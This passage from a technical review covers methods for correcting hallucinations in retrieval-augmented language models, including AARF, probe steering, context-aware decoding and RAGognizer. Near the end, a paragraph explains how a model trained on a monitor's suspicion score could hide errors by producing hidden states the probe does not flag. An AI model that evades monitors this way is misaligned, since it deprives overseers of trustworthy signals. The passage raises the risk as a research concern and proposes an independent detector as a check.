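Sun and colleagues use ReDeEP's suspicion score to trigger a correction called AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN). When a token's score exceeds a threshold, AARF amplifies the output of selected copying heads and weakens the output of selected feed-forward layers. They multiplied these outputs by 5 and 0.2 for RAGTruth, and by 2 and 0.5 for Dolly.

Suppose that at the token "at", the copying heads add 1 to the logit of "6" and the feed-forward layers add 2 to the logit of "5". If nothing else affects the two logits, "5" leads by 1. AARF's stronger setting raises the heads' contribution to 5 and cuts the feed-forward layers' contribution to 0.4, so "6" leads by 4.6. This would repair the error if the heads had found the right time and the feed-forward layers had overridden it, but it would reinforce the mistake if the heads had copied the wrong number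 from the page.

The evidence for AARF is limited. GPT-4o compared answers written with and without it, and more often judged the AARF answer to be more truthful. But the prompt identified the AARF answer and listed it first, either of which could have biased the verdict. The edit may also be very broad. If AARF alters the same feed-forward layers that ReDeEP reads, it cuts the output of nearly all the feed-forward layers in Llama-3-8B to a fifth of its normal level.

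### Does a direction that detects errors also correct them?

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the hidden state along which errors and correct answers differ. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether pushing the state along such a direction corrects errors, using 500 trivia questions and seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, then added multiples of it at one layer, at the last position before the answer. None of the six strengths they tried on each model corrected a wrong answer.

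The result supports the objection that detecting an error is not enough to correct it, but the experiment has weaknesses. The correction rate stayed at zero even when the models sampled their answers at random, which alone should turn some wrong answers right. This suggests a fault in the set-up or the scoring. The probes also detected errors poorly, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and Roy and colleagues did not test edits at several layers or positions at once.

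*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar gap with a much better detector. In its tests, a linear probe perfectly distinguished invented names from real ones, but steering along the probe's direction made fabrication worse. The direction that made the models refuse was nearly perpendicular to the probe's, with a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. Rotating the steering direction by 15° towards refusal raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test, but this partial fix still produced refusals rather than right answers.

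This is unsurprising, because a direction shared by many kinds of error does not contain the answer to a particular question. Faithfulness errors should be easier to correct in one respect, because the right closing time is in the prompt and an edit only has to make the model use it. The gains from guided decoding and GAME on XSum show that this is sometimes possible.

### Favouring the context at every step

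Context-aware decoding, introduced in 2023, does without an alarm. The model computes its next-token probabilities twice, with and without the context, and the program favours tokens that the context makes more likely. In Huang's notation:

score(token) = a × log p(token with context) − b × log p(token without context)

The program turns the scores back into probabilities with the softmax function. Suppose that a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, and that the model gives these probabilities after "It closes at":

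| Token | With the page | Without the page | After context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| "5" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| "7" | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The method makes the right time more likely without first checking whether the model is about to make an error, so it can't overlook an error that a detector would miss. However, it also changes steps where no correction was needed, and it requires a second run of the model for every token. Huang also notes that a token with a tiny probability without the context can get a high score even if it is implausible with the context. Some versions therefore restrict the choice to tokens that are already plausible according to the model's own probabilities.

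Context-aware decoding offers less protection against "free parking". If the model assigns "free" a probability of 0.20 both with and without the page, the formula scores the token at log 0.20, with no penalty. Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, a later method that Huang describes, addresses this by adding a third prompt that tells the model to abstain. It mixes the logits from the three prompts and gives more weight to abstaining when the model seems confident in neither its memory nor the context.

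### Retraining with a detection loss

Retraining acts before the model writes anything. Ridder and colleagues trained RAGognizer's small detection network together with the model's adapters by minimising a joint loss:

total loss = language loss + λ × detection loss

The language loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the answer tokens. The detection loss is the token-by-token probe loss described earlier, without extra weight for inconsistent tokens. Ridder and colleagues set λ to 1. If the model gives an inconsistent token a probability of 0.5 and the token's detection score is 0.2, the language loss for that token is 0.69 and the detection loss is 1.61.

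The training data came from RAGognize, the dataset of Wikipedia facts too recent for the answering models to have seen in their own training. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the facts into varied questions, some with typing errors or misleading hints. Each question came with passages on similar topics. Prompts had an answerable version, in which one of the passages contained the answer, and an unanswerable version, in which none did. Four models each responded to 2,315 answerable and 2,308 unanswerable prompts, which gave 18,492 answers. Ridder and colleagues used 40% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

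The table shows results on the test prompts. "Text only" means ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, without a detection network.

| | Llama-2-7B: original | Llama-2-7B: text only | Llama-2-7B: joint loss | Qwen3-4B: original | Qwen3-4B: joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an inconsistency | 56.98% | 43.83% | 13.29% | 5.57% | 3.59% |
| On answerable prompts | 43.02% | 60.89% | 15.53% | 8.25% | 5.50% |
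| On unanswerable prompts | 70.94% | 26.78% | 11.06% | 2.89% | 1.69% |
| Refusals (ideal: 50%) | 23.04% | 66.63% | 45.21% | 45.17% | 46.79% |

Training Llama-2-7B with the joint loss removed about three-quarters of its inconsistent answers. Much of the improvement came from learning to refuse when the passages lacked the answer, but errors on answerable prompts fell sharply too. Qwen3-4B already refused at about the right rate, and its error rate fell by only two percentage points, or about a third. The large gain for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, is therefore a poor guide to how much the method would improve a current one.

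It is also unclear why the joint loss reduces errors. The detection loss rewards the network for recognising inconsistent tokens but doesn't reward the model for avoiding them, and the language loss as written covers every token of a training answer, including the inconsistent ones. Ridder and colleagues attribute the reduction to the clearer separation in the hidden states. Another possibility is that Llama-2-7B learned to imitate better answers, since the dataset includes answers by the newer Llama-3.1-8B. The text-only comparison doesn't rule this out because it used different training answers. Training on the same answers with λ set to zero would help settle the question.

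Some examples from Obeso and colleagues suggest that detection training can make a model more cautious. After they trained Llama-3.3-70B with adapters and a probe on its final layer, it still named the wrong referee in one answer but added that it could not confirm the name. But these are selected examples, and the adapters can also harm the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained only for detection cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. GPT-4.1 judged the altered model's answers better than the original's only 35.9% of the time. Adding a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities raised these figures to 71.2% and 52.8%, and the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.89.

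Training on a monitor's signal might also make the monitor less informative, especially if developers reward the model for getting low suspicion scores. The model could then earn the reward by writing "6", or by writing "5" with a hidden state that the probe does not recognise as an error. In RAGognizer, joint training instead raised the AUROC for separating inconsistent tokens by Llama-2-7B's hidden states from 0.79 to 0.90, but its loss rewards accurate detection. Neither Ridder and colleagues nor Obeso and colleagues rewarded a model for low suspicion scores, so their results do not show how serious the problem would be. A developer who did so could check for the problem with a separate detector that plays no part in training, such as one that reads only the text.

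### When the context is wrong

All the corrections so far treat the context as correct. Suppose again that the clinic moved in 2023 and its page wrongly gives 2024. With the page, the model gives "2024" a probability of 0.60 and "2023" a probability of 0.40. Without it, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. With the same weights as before, context-aware decoding raises the probability of the wrong year from 0.60 to 0.85. As Huang points out, a token that depends heavily on the passage may be the one the passage gets wrong, so the same correction can make an answer more faithful to the context but less factual.

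If a user wants to know when the clinic really moved, a service could treat the flag on "2023" as a sign that the output and the page disagree, and show both years instead of silently giving only the page's.

Astute RAG, another method in Huang's review, similarly has the model generate text from what it learned in training, keeps this text separate from the retrieved passages, and groups the claims that agree while tracking where each came from. Labelling the sources had little effect on accuracy, which rose by 2.1 points on Natural Questions, fell by 0.7 on TriviaQA, and rose by 0.6 overall. Counting how many passages agree is not a safe substitute, because several web pages may have copied the same mistake. To settle when the clinic moved, the service would need a more reliable source, such as a dated announcement from the clinic.
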